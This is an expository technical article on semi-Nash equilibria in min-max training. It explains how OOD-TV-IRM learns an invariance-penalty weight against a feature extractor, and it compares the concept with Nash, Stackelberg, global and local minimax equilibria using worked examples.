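# Semi-Nash equilibria in min-max training: what they are and how they trade training loss against robustness to shifted data

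## Training environments, invariance penalties and two-player games

A semi-Nash equilibrium is a solution concept for machine-learning training in which one network adjusts its parameters to lower a number and another adjusts its own to raise it. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) introduced the term in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, for a method meant to keep models reliable on data unlike their training data. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. In a semi-Nash equilibrium, only one player's choice has to be a best reply. The other player has made the choice that gives it the best result once its opponent has replied, but it might still gain by switching if the opponent's choice stayed fixed.

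The definition draws on older work about classifiers that fail when their data change and about zero-sum games in which it matters who moves first.

### Learning the background instead of the animal

Suppose someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Sorting green pictures from beige ones gives a low training error but the wrong answer for a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present this as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had already shown real examples in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where recognition systems of the time identified cows correctly in alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches. Their data set came from twenty wildlife camera traps, and systems trained on a handful of locations did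 poorly at new ones. *WildIng* (2026) combines those photographs with pictures from the African savanna to test how models cope with a change of region.

An environment is a setting in which someone collected data, such as a camera location, a country or a decade, and each environment has its own distribution. A deployed model may face environments that were not in its training data. A feature is spurious if its relation to the target changes between environments, as the green background's does, and invariant if that relation stays the same, as we hope it does for the animal's shape. Differences between environments therefore help identify spurious features. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cow and grass is strong but varies by country. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures discards this information.

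Ordinary training pools the data from all the training environments. The risk Rᵉ(f) of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss on data from e. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the f with the lowest average loss over all the training data, a criterion that does not separate stable correlations from unstable ones. A low training loss may therefore mean very little if the test data are shifted, meaning that they follow a different distribution from the training data. Performance on shifted data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as minimising the worst-case risk, which is the largest Rᵉ(f) over all possible environments, seen and unseen.

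In their three-variable example, the cause X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and the effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares regression of Y on both variables gives X₁ the coefficient 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ²+1). These are about 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² = 10, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. The regression relies almost entirely on the effect because X₂ matches the target with very little noise in training. If a new environment sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the predictions are worthless. Regressing on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 for any σ², and it is the only rule here whose worst-case risk stays finite.

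Minimising the largest risk across the training environments does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a predictor that does this is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In this example, every such average favours X₂.

### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into two parts. A feature extractor Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction, written w∘Φ. (The word "classifier" covers the last layer of a regression model as well.) IRM then asks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

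minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every training environment e.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common losses, this condition means that the expected target, given the features, must be the same in all training environments wherever their features overlap. A green background fails because "green" predicts "cow" with a different probability in each country. A feature extractor that outputs nothing useful easily satisfies the condition, but the loss in the first line rules it out.

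The trouble is that the problem has two levels. Every candidate Φ requires a separate minimisation in each environment just to find out whether the constraint holds. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical substitute, IRMv1, in a few moves. They drop the hard constraint and add a penalty for how far w is from optimal in each environment. The obvious penalty, the distance between w and that environment's own best classifier, turns out to jump exactly at the invariant solution, so they measure instead how badly w violates the conditions for an optimum, which varies smoothly. That leaves a loophole. One can shrink the features and enlarge w by the same factor, and the penalty fades to nothing while the predictions stay as they were. They close it by holding w at the number 1, which makes Φ the whole predictor:

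minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

When the loss is convex in w, a nonzero slope in environment e means that scaling all predictions slightly up or down, for example by 1.01 or 0.99, would lower the loss there, so the classifier "1" is not optimal in e. If the slope is zero in every environment, no rescaling lowers the loss in any of them, and the classifier "1" is optimal in all of them. In deep learning, a zero slope can also mark a maximum, as Lai and Wang (2024) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*.

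The factor λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 the method is plain ERM, and a larger λ gives more invariance but a higher training loss. In IRMv1 the experimenter sets λ to a single value before training, usually by trying several values on held-out data. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) notes that many later methods have the same form, training loss plus λ times an invariance term. *RMBRec* (2026) calls IRMv1 the most widely adopted implementation of IRM but says its gradient penalty is hard to optimise.

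An experiment on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits, shows how much the penalty can change the results. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape alone can exceed 75% accuracy. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A model given only grey images, which could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. Compared with ERM, IRM was nearly 17 points less accurate in training but almost 50 points more accurate on the shifted data. However, this is a toy problem built to reverse the colour correlation, and the paper's proof that invariance carries over to unseen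 environments covers only linear representations with enough diverse training environments.

### The penalty as total variation

Total variation measures how much a function changes over its whole domain by adding up the size of its gradient at every point. Image processing has long used it to remove noise, since noise increases a picture's total variation. Lai and Wang interpret the IRMv1 penalty in these terms. They let the classifier depend on the environment, w = w(e), so that going from one environment to another means moving w. The gradient of the risk in w then measures how fast the loss changes as the environment does, and averaging the squared gradient over the environments gives a total variation of the risk, in its squared form. This interpretation needs some conditions, which are mostly technical. A less technical one is that the environment must affect the loss only through w,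 with Φ uncorrelated with the environment. Lai and Wang defend this condition on the ground that Φ is the invariant feature extractor one intends to learn, but that describes Φ better at the end of a successful training run than at the beginning.

The reading suggests a variant. Write |∇R| for the size of the gradient of the risk in w. The two penalties are

- ℓ2 form (IRMv1): the average of |∇R|²
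- ℓ1 form: the average of |∇R|, then squared.

Squaring the gradient before averaging gives steep places more weight. If a function climbs from 0 to 1 over a stretch of width h, its gradient there is 1/h. The absolute gradient adds up to 1 however short the stretch, while the squared gradient adds up to 1/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. The absolute form therefore tolerates sharp edges, which is why it can clean up images without blurring outlines. Lai and Wang use the coarea formula, a theorem equating the total absolute gradient with the combined size of all the function's contours, to argue that the ℓ1 form will favour a "blocky" risk, flat over whole ranges of environments. Their version of the formula assumes that w spreads continuously over its space, but real training runs have only a handful of environments, each supplying one point, so the argument is better taken as motivation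 than as proof.

Their results modestly favour the ℓ1 penalty. In a simulation with five invariant and ten spurious features, the ℓ1 version put 64.9% of its total feature weight on the invariant ones, compared with 58.9% for the ℓ2 version. Mean test accuracy was 75.6% with ℓ1 and 74.5% with ℓ2, with standard deviations of about three points over ten runs. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) has since applied the ℓ1 penalty to editing models that handle both text and images.

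Wang and colleagues build mainly on the ℓ1 form. Call it the variation penalty:

V(Φ) = (average of |∇R(w∘Φ)| over the training environments)².

V(Φ) is never negative, and zero means that the training environments show no variation. To illustrate this with a made-up one-feature regression, let the input x and the target y both have mean 0 and variance 1, and predict y by s·x. The correlation between x and y is 0.9 in one training environment, 0.7 in the other, and −0.5 after the shift. In an environment with correlation ρ, the mean squared error is 1 − 2ρs + s², and its slope in w at w = 1 is 2s(s − ρ).

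| Coefficient s | Average training loss | Slope where ρ = 0.9 | Slope where ρ = 0.7 | V, ℓ1 form | Penalty, ℓ2 form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.0324 | 0.0648 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ERM picks s = 0.8, a compromise that is slightly wrong in both environments. The two forms agree there because the slopes have equal size, but they differ at s = 0.9, where all the variation is in one environment. V is zero only at s = 0, where the model ignores the feature. Moving from s = 0.8 to s = 0 almost triples the training loss, but after the shift the error at s = 0 is still 1, while at s = 0.8 it is 2.44.

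### Two players and one number

When λ is fixed in advance, training on "training loss plus λV" is an ordinary minimisation. It becomes a game when a second player controls part of the objective and tries to maximise it.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player chooses φ to minimize a number g(ψ,φ) and the other chooses ψ to maximize it, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a player's best choice when the other's choice is held fixed. If φ and ψ are best responses to each other, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Such a pair is called a saddle point, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

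A saddle point does not always exist. The cow example can be turned into a game in which a learner chooses between the background rule and the shape rule, and an opponent chooses which photographs to test it on. Each entry is the number of errors in ten photographs, and the numbers are invented. The shape rule does slightly worse on grass because tall grass hides the legs.

| Learner's rule | Opponent picks grass | Opponent picks sand |
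|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 8 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the learner, who minimises errors, commits first. If it chooses the background rule, the opponent, who maximises errors, replies with sand and the learner makes 8 errors. If it chooses the shape rule, the opponent replies with grass and the learner makes 3. The learner therefore chooses the shape rule, and the min-max value is 3. If the opponent commits first, the learner answers grass with the background rule and makes 1 error, or answers sand with the shape rule and makes 2. The opponent therefore chooses sand, and the max-min value is 2, so each player does better by one error when moving second.

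It can never hurt to go second. For any pair of choices, the lowest g the learner could reach against ψ is at most g(ψ,φ), and g(ψ,φ) is at most the highest g the opponent could reach against φ. The lower bound depends only on ψ and the upper bound only on φ, so even the best lower bound cannot exceed the best upper bound:

max over ψ of (min over φ of g) ≤ min over φ of (max over ψ of g).

When the two sides are equal and the players can attain them, the game has a saddle point and the order of moves does not matter. For instance, if the shape rule made 4 errors on sand instead of 2, both orders would lead to the shape rule on sand, with 4 errors, and neither player could do better by switching alone.

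In the table as it stands, the sides are 2 and 3, and no cell is stable. When the learner commits first, the outcome is shape and grass. Grass is the opponent's best response to the shape rule, but the learner's best response to grass is the background rule, which makes 1 error instead of 3. If the learner switches to it, the opponent moves to sand, the learner returns to shape, the opponent returns to grass, and the cycle repeats. The shape rule is still the right choice for a learner who has to commit, because the background rule exposes it to 8 errors.

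John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in finite games like this one if the players can randomise. Here the learner would use the background rule one time in eight, the opponent would pick grass three times in four, and the expected number of errors would be 2.75 whoever moved first. But training normally produces one set of parameters rather than a random choice among several, so the gap can persist and we have to specify who moves first.

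The order of moves is fairly natural for shifted data, because the modeller chooses a model before the deployment environment is set. The OOD goal is therefore a min-max problem in which the predictor moves first. Wang and colleagues keep that order but replace the environment with a weight network Ψ, which plays against the feature extractor Φ and learns the penalty weight λ that the experimenter sets in IRMv1. The payoff g(Ψ,Φ) is the average training loss plus λ times the penalty V(Φ). Ψ receives g and Φ receives −g.

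## The definition of a semi-Nash equilibrium

Wang and colleagues call their method OOD-TV-IRM, after out-of-distribution generalisation, total variation and invariant risk minimisation. With L(Φ) for the average training loss, its objective is

minimise over Φ the maximum over Ψ of g(Ψ,Φ), where g(Ψ,Φ) = L(Φ) + λ(Ψ,Φ) · V(Φ).

Ψ appears only inside λ. The weight network cannot change the training loss or the variation penalty, only how heavily the variation counts.

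Lai and Wang argued that λ should also depend on the feature extractor Φ if the training objective is to match the OOD goal, the worst-case risk. Whenever V(Φ) is positive, λ must equal the worst-case risk minus L(Φ), all divided by V(Φ), for L(Φ) + λV(Φ) to equal the worst-case risk. In the one-feature example, if the shifted environment is the worst case, λ would have to be (2.44 − 0.36)/0.0256, or about 81, at s = 0.8. At s = 0.9 it would have to be (2.71 − 0.37)/0.0324, or about 72, so no constant weight fits both.

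The calculation uses the error in an environment not used in training, so nobody can carry it out in practice. Lai and Wang argued that a suitable weight exists in general but gave no workable way to build one. Wang and colleagues use a network to produce the weight. The network takes as input the parameters of the feature extractor, which number 545 in their house-price experiment and 11,180,113 in their largest image experiment. Ψ denotes the network's weights and biases, which they train to make the penalty large rather than to match the ratio above.

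They also describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, a term from constrained optimisation. To minimise L(Φ) subject to V(Φ) = 0, one can add λV(Φ) to the objective and let an opponent maximise the result over all λ ≥ 0. Any Φ that violates the constraint then incurs an infinite penalty, so the minimiser must satisfy the constraint. Textbooks call the minimisation the primal problem and the maximisation the dual. In OOD-TV-IRM, the parameters that produce λ are bounded, so the penalty is finite and the best Φ may keep some variation.

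### When nobody has labelled the environments

OOD-TV-IRM needs data sorted by environment. For unsorted data Wang and colleagues have a second version, OOD-TV-Minimax, with a third variable ρ (unrelated to the correlation ρ of the one-feature example). It is a network that reads side information, such as the year a house was built or the latitude and longitude of a satellite image, and outputs weights ρ₁, …, ρ_E over E inferred environments. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The idea comes from ZIN, an earlier method that also learned its environments. The objective is

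minimise over Φ the maximum over ρ and Ψ of h(ρ,Ψ,Φ), where h(ρ,Ψ,Φ) = L(Φ) + λ(Ψ,Φ) · (Σᵢ ρᵢ |∇Rᵢ|)²

and |∇Rᵢ| is the size of the risk's gradient in w in environment i. The training loss still counts all environments equally, and ρ affects only the penalty. Because the sum is linear in the weights, it is largest when all the weight is on the environment with the steepest slope. In the one-feature example at s = 0.9, the slopes are 0 and 0.36. Equal weights give a penalty of 0.18² = 0.0324, while the worst ρ gives 0.36² = 0.1296. At s = 0.8 both slopes have size 0.16, and ρ makes no difference.

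The maximising player now controls the pair (ρ,Ψ) instead of Ψ alone. The definition of equilibrium is otherwise the same, so what follows is mostly about g.

### The two conditions

For a fixed Φ, let Ψmax(Φ) be a choice of Ψ that makes λ(Ψ,Φ)V(Φ) as large as possible. It also makes g as large as possible, since L(Φ) does not involve Ψ. Definition 1 of Wang and colleagues calls a pair (Ψ*,Φ*) a semi-Nash equilibrium of g if

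1. g(Ψ*,Φ*) ≥ g(Ψ,Φ*) for every Ψ, and
2. g(Ψ*,Φ*) = g(Ψmax(Φ*),Φ*) ≤ g(Ψmax(Φ),Φ) for every Φ.

Condition 1 makes Ψ* a best response to Φ*. The equality in condition 2 follows from this, because Ψ* and Ψmax(Φ*) are both best responses to Φ* and must give the same value of g. The inequality constrains the feature extractor. The worst-case objective G(Φ) = g(Ψmax(Φ),Φ) is the value of g when the weight network is a best response to Φ. In this notation, the inequality is G(Φ*) ≤ G(Φ), so Φ* minimises G.

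A Nash equilibrium requires g(Ψ*,Φ*) ≤ g(Ψ*,Φ) for every Φ, with Ψ held fixed at Ψ*. In condition 2, the maximising player instead chooses the best Ψ for each Φ. That choice gives a value of g at least as high as Ψ* does, so g(Ψ*,Φ) ≤ G(Φ), and any Φ* that meets the Nash requirement also minimises G. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore semi-Nash. The reverse can fail, because even when Φ* minimises G, another Φ may give a lower g with Ψ fixed at Ψ*.

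Wang and colleagues use "semi" to refer to this asymmetry, which they think suits the task. The modeller wants a feature extractor that is robust to the most adverse weight. The weight network is auxiliary and can depend on the feature extractor.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Theorem 2 of the same paper makes three assumptions:

- The risk R(w∘Φ) is continuous in w and Φ together and differentiable in w.
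- The weight λ is continuous in Ψ and Φ together.
- All parameters range over a closed and bounded set.

It concludes that any solution of the min-max problem is a semi-Nash equilibrium. Most of the proof goes into showing that there is a solution at all:

1. Fix Φ. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its maximum (the extreme value theorem), so some Ψ gives the largest possible weight. Call that weight Λ(Φ).
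2. Λ is continuous. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are close, the Ψ that is best against Φ₂ gives almost the same weight against Φ₁. Λ(Φ₁) can therefore be at most slightly smaller than Λ(Φ₂), and the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the two are close.
3. G(Φ) = L(Φ) + Λ(Φ)V(Φ) is a sum and product of continuous functions, so G is continuous.
4. By the extreme value theorem again, G attains its minimum at some Φ*. Together with Ψ* = Ψmax(Φ*), this solves the min-max problem.

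In the version with ρ, the penalty is continuous because it is the square of a linear function of ρ, and the same steps work with (ρ,Ψ) in place of Ψ.

A solution of the min-max problem satisfies both conditions of the definition. It has Ψ* = Ψmax(Φ*), which is condition 1, and its Φ* minimises G, which is condition 2. Saying that every solution is semi-Nash therefore nearly restates the definition, so the theorem's main contribution is to show that a semi-Nash equilibrium exists.

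Step 3 has a small gap. It needs V, which is built from the gradient of the risk in w, to be continuous in Φ. Wang and colleagues say that taking this gradient does not affect continuity in Φ, but their assumptions do not guarantee it. For a counterexample with one environment and a single number φ for Φ, let R = w + φ² − φ·sin((w − 1)/φ) for φ ≠ 0 and R = w for φ = 0. This risk is continuous in w and φ together and differentiable in w. At w = 1, its slope in w is 0 for every φ ≠ 0 but 1 at φ = 0. With any positive weight, G equals 1 + φ² everywhere except at φ = 0, where it jumps above 1. G therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, so no minimiser exists. Assuming that the gradient in w is also continuous in Φ closes the gap. Squared error and cross-entropy satisfy this assumption with ordinary neural networks, so the gap matters little for the cases that Wang and colleagues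 have in mind.

They justify bounding the parameter set on the grounds that a computer can only store numbers up to a certain size. That is enough for the theorem, but the location of the equilibrium still depends heavily on the bound. In their weight networks, a larger final bias always gives a larger λ, so an exact best response pushes that bias to the edge of the allowed set.

Wang and colleagues also take the theorem to indicate that the method balances training loss and OOD generalisation at a semi-Nash equilibrium. Neither condition refers to an environment outside the training data, so the theorem does not establish such a balance.

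### An older notion

The solution concept predates 2025. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a global minimax point of a function f(x,y), where x minimises and y maximises, as a pair (x*,y*) in which y* maximises f(x*,·) and x* minimises the maximum of f(x,y) over y. These are the two conditions of Definition 1, with Φ in place of x, Ψ in place of y and g in place of f, so anything proved about global minimax points also holds for semi-Nash equilibria.

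Jin and colleagues give it a still older name, Stackelberg equilibrium. *Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PL Condition for Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2023) also treats the two names as synonyms. In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. In OOD-TV-IRM, the feature extractor is the leader and the weight network is the follower.

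The follower chooses Ψ from the same set whatever Φ the leader chooses. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) studies the more general case in which that set can depend on Φ, which it calls a "min-max Stackelberg game."

Two familiar kinds of training have the same structure. In adversarial training, Jin and colleagues explain, one player picks a classifier and the other then picks the noise that harms it most. In a generative adversarial network, a generator comes first and a discriminator then learns to tell its output from real data. The existence result in Theorem 2 was also already known. Jin and colleagues note that a continuous f on closed and bounded sets always has a global minimax point, by the extreme value theorem, which is the same result once g is known to be continuous. Wang and colleagues cite none of this work, though they introduce their term only "in the context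 of this paper".

Earlier work also suggests that such a point can be hard to find. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, know of no efficient way to find the global minimum of the worst-case objective when it is not convex. They add that finding the other player's exact best response is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Approximating that response can change which choice is optimal for the minimising player, because the choice is optimal only relative to the responses it faces. Training with neural networks has both problems, so the equilibrium that Theorem 2 guarantees may be computationally infeasible to find.

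### A game with two numbers

A small game shows the definition at work. Let φ and ψ lie between −1 and 1, let φ minimise and ψ maximise, and let

g(ψ,φ) = r(φ − 1)² + (ψ − φ)².

The first term stands for the training loss and pulls φ towards 1, with a strength set by the positive number r. The second term stands for the weighted penalty, and one can think of it as λ(ψ,φ) with V fixed at 1.

Start with the maximising player. To make (ψ − φ)² large, ψ goes to whichever end of the interval is farther from φ. That is −1 when φ is positive and 1 when φ is negative, and at φ = 0 the two ends are equally good. The distance is 1 + |φ| in every case, so

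G(φ) = r(φ − 1)² + (1 + |φ|)².

With r = 3, the slope of G for positive φ is 8φ − 4, which is zero at φ = 0.5. For negative φ, G equals 4(1 − φ)², which is always above 4. The semi-Nash equilibrium is therefore φ = 0.5 and ψ = −1, with value 3 · 0.25 + 2.25 = 3. It is also a Nash equilibrium. If ψ stays at −1, the minimising player's objective is 3(φ − 1)² + (φ + 1)², which is also lowest at φ = 0.5.

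A weaker training loss changes the result. With r = 0.5, the slope of G is 3φ + 1 for positive φ, so G increases there. For negative φ, G equals 1.5(1 − φ)², which falls as φ approaches zero. G therefore has its minimum value of 1.5 at φ = 0, a kink where the slope jumps from −3 to 1. Both ψ = 1 and ψ = −1 are best responses to φ = 0, so the game has two semi-Nash equilibria with the same φ.

Neither of them is a Nash equilibrium. If ψ stays at 1, the φ player does better by moving to 1, where g is 0. If ψ stays at −1, the φ player does better by moving to −1/3, where g is 4/3. No other pair is a Nash equilibrium either. The best response to any φ is ψ = 1 or ψ = −1, so an equilibrium would need one of those values of ψ, with φ = 1 or φ = −1/3 to match. But the best response to φ = 1 is ψ = −1, and the best response to φ = −1/3 is ψ = 1, so neither of these pairs is an equilibrium.

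| | r = 3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| φ at the semi-Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0 |
| ψ at the semi-Nash equilibrium | −1 | −1 or 1 |
| Min-max value (φ commits first) | 3 | 3/2 |
| Max-min value (ψ commits first) | 3 | 4/3 |
| Best φ if ψ stays put | 0.5 | −1/3 against −1; 1 against 1 |
| Nash equilibrium in single choices | yes | none |

The max-min value is the maximum over ψ of the minimum of g over φ. For fixed ψ, the minimum is at φ = (r + ψ)/(r + 1), where g equals r(1 − ψ)²/(r + 1). This is largest at ψ = −1, where it equals 4r/(r + 1). For r ≥ 1 a saddle point exists, so the min-max value is the same. For r < 1 the min-max value is 1 + r, which exceeds the max-min value by (1 − r)²/(1 + r), or 1/6 at r = 0.5.

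In the borderline case r = 1, the solution is again φ = 0, with either ψ = 1 or ψ = −1. Both pairs are semi-Nash, but only the one with ψ = −1 is a Nash equilibrium, because against ψ = 1 the minimising player would switch to φ = 1. The definition requires Ψ* to be a best response to Φ*, but some best responses give the minimising player an incentive to move away from Φ*.

### When semi-Nash is also Nash

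A simple condition on λ guarantees that a semi-Nash equilibrium is also Nash for at least one choice of Ψ. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this result, but it follows from their definition. Suppose that a single Ψ, call it Ψ̄, gives the largest weight for every Φ. Then G(Φ) = g(Ψ̄,Φ) for every Φ, so any Φ* that minimises the worst-case objective G is a best response to Ψ̄. Ψ̄ is also a best response to Φ*, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

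This covers every λ that depends on Ψ alone. It also covers any λ of the form a(Ψ)·b(Φ) with b never negative, since the Ψ that maximises a is then best for every Φ. The two notions can therefore differ only if the Ψ that maximises the weight changes with Φ, not merely the weight itself. Even then they may agree, as the two-number game shows. The best ψ switches sign at φ = 0 for every r. With r = 3 the solution is at 0.5, away from the switch, and the two notions agree, but with r = 0.5 the solution is exactly at the switching point.

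In the published weight networks, the maximiser does change with Φ. The network for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used here for recognising smiles, has 16 hidden units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the 8,225 parameters of Φ, adds a bias and replaces a negative result with zero. A second layer combines the 16 results, and the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), turns the total into a positive weight. If every number in Ψ may lie anywhere between −B and B, maximising λ requires each first-layer weight to be B where the matching parameter of Φ is positive and −B where it is negative, and all the other numbers in Ψ to be B. The best Ψ therefore changes whenever a parameter of Φ changes sign.

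One can go further and show that a semi-Nash equilibrium of this model is almost never Nash. The feature extractor for CelebA also has 16 hidden units. Swapping two of them, with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction as it was, so L and V do not change. But the swap moves parameters into positions where their signs no longer agree with the signs stored in Ψ*, and λ(Ψ*,Φ) falls. If V(Φ*) is positive, the minimising player can thus lower g by reshuffling its own units while Ψ stays put, and Φ* is not a best response to Ψ*. (The argument assumes that no parameter of Φ* is exactly zero and that at least two hidden units differ somewhere in their signs, which is hard to avoid with 514 parameters each.)

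The swap leaves the predictor unchanged as a function, so its loss is the same in every environment, seen or unseen. The minimising player gains only because the weight network takes raw parameters as input, and its output can change with their order. The swap cannot lower G, because Ψ would respond to the swapped parameters and restore the old weight. For this architecture, then, it makes more sense to require that Φ minimise the worst-case objective than that it be a best response to a fixed Ψ*, although Wang and colleagues give a different reason for preferring this requirement.

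### When the variation penalty is zero

If a semi-Nash equilibrium has V(Φ*) = 0, then every Ψ forms a semi-Nash equilibrium with Φ*, even one that gives the penalty no weight. The penalty at Φ* is λ times zero, so g(Ψ,Φ*) equals L(Φ*) for every Ψ. Every Ψ is therefore a best response, and condition 1 holds. Condition 2 requires only that Φ* minimise G, which doesn't depend on Ψ*.

The one-feature regression gives an example if the modeller can either use the feature (s = 0.8) or ignore it (s = 0), and the weight can range from 0 to 100. At s = 0 the loss is 1 and V is 0, so G is 1. At s = 0.8, G is 0.36 + 100 · 0.0256 = 2.92. So s = 0 minimises the worst-case objective G, and it satisfies the definition with a weight of 100, 5 or 0. But if the weight stayed at 0, the modeller could return to s = 0.8 and reduce the loss to 0.36. The networks that end in softplus cannot output exactly zero,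 but they can come close enough for the same thing to happen.

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, f(x,y) = xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. Every pair with x = 0 is a global minimax point, but the only saddle point is (0, 0). In such cases, the learned weight at an equilibrium does not indicate how strongly training had to penalise variation to get there.

The restriction to two values of s matters in the regression. If s can take any value, a small positive s lowers the training loss by about 1.6s and adds about 2.56λs² to the penalty. For any finite λ, the reduction in loss exceeds the added penalty when s is small enough, so s = 0 never minimises G, and the equilibrium keeps at least a little of the unreliable feature.

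## How it differs from Nash, local and other equilibria

At r = 0.5, the two-number game has no Nash equilibrium, and its semi-Nash equilibria have φ = 0. Other solution concepts give different points, some with a much higher worst-case objective G. A pair (φ, ψ) can have a low g even when a different ψ would give a higher g for the same φ.

Zhang and colleagues explain the global equilibrium concepts in terms of what each player knows. In a Nash equilibrium, each player knows the other's exact choice and still has no reason to change. In a global minimax point (the older name for a semi-Nash equilibrium), only the maximising player knows the other's choice, so the minimising player prepares for the worst reply. Reversing the roles gives a global maximin point. They cite a textbook theorem that a pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is both a global minimax point and a global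 maximin point. With r = 0.5, the only global maximin point of the two-number game has φ = −1/3 and ψ = −1, while the global minimax points all have φ = 0. No pair is both, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

### Points that withstand small moves

Finding a Nash equilibrium is NP-hard in general, unless g is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. Much of the research on min-max training therefore focuses on local Nash equilibria. Jin and colleagues define these as pairs of choices in which neither player can do better by moving a distance of at most some δ > 0 while the other stays put.

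A local Nash equilibrium protects the minimising player only against replies close to the maximising player's current one. For example, the point (ψ, φ) = (−1, −1/3) is a local Nash equilibrium. The minimising player's choice, φ = −1/3, is the best response to ψ = −1 over the whole interval. The part of g that depends on ψ is (ψ + 1/3)², which falls as ψ moves up from −1, so no small move helps the maximising player. But moving to ψ = 1 raises that term from 4/9 to 16/9 and doubles g from 4/3 to 8/3. G is therefore 8/3 at φ = −1/3, compared with 1.5 at φ = 0.

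Some games have no local Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give the example sin(x + y), with x and y ranging over all real numbers. A local Nash equilibrium could exist only where both slopes are zero, which happens where the sine is 1 or −1. Neither case is an equilibrium, because the minimising player can lower the value from 1 with a small move, and the maximising player can raise it from −1.

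Jin and colleagues propose local minimax points for games in which the players move in order. The first player may move a short distance, and the second may then reply with a short move of its own. A point (x*, y*) is local minimax if y* is a local maximum of f(x*,·) and, for every small enough ε, x* is a local minimum of the largest value of f(x,y) over all y within ε of y*, taken as a function of x.

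Their example f(x,y) = −x² + 5xy − y² shows the difference between a local Nash equilibrium and a local minimax point. At (0, 0) the function curves downwards in x, so the minimising player gains by moving either way if y stays at 0. The point is therefore not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the maximising player can reply, its best choice is y = 2.5x, which raises f to 5.25x². The move then leaves the minimising player worse off, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

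Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, so (−1, −1/3) is one, and it is the only one in the two-number game at r = 0.5. Since g curves upwards in ψ, a local maximum must be at ψ = −1 or ψ = 1. If ψ = 1, the minimising player moves to φ = 1, where ψ = 1 is the maximising player's worst choice, so only ψ = −1 remains.

The semi-Nash equilibria, in contrast, are not local minimax points. At φ = 0 and ψ = 1, if ψ can only move slightly, it cannot reach −1, so the minimising player can lower g by increasing φ. The choice φ = 0 is right only because ψ can jump across the interval. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point need not be a local one, unlike a global minimum in ordinary minimisation, which is always a local minimum. In their example, 0.2xy − cos(y) with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, the replies y = π and y = −π are equally good at x = 0.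 The best reply is near π when x is slightly positive and near −π when x is slightly negative. The worst case is lowest at x = 0, even though the slope in x is not zero for either reply.

Local minimax points may also fail to exist. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is local minimax if f is twice differentiable and two further conditions hold for every fixed x: all local maxima in y are global, and f is strongly concave (curves downwards at some minimum rate) near them. The two-number game breaks both conditions. The CelebA weight network breaks at least the second, because its output goes through softplus, which curves upwards, so g is convex in the final bias and cannot be strongly concave. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a local search in OOD-TV-IRM targets the semi-Nash solution.

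φ = 0 would qualify under an older definition, which Yuri Evtushenko gave in 1974. That definition requires only that a pair be a global minimax point within some neighbourhood, which may be as large as the whole square. Jin and colleagues object that this property is not really local, since it can depend on the function's values far away.

First-order stationarity is an even weaker condition. In the interior of the allowed set, both slopes must be zero. At the edge, a slope may be nonzero if it points out of the set, where the player cannot move. If the set is closed, bounded and convex and the slopes are continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such point exists.

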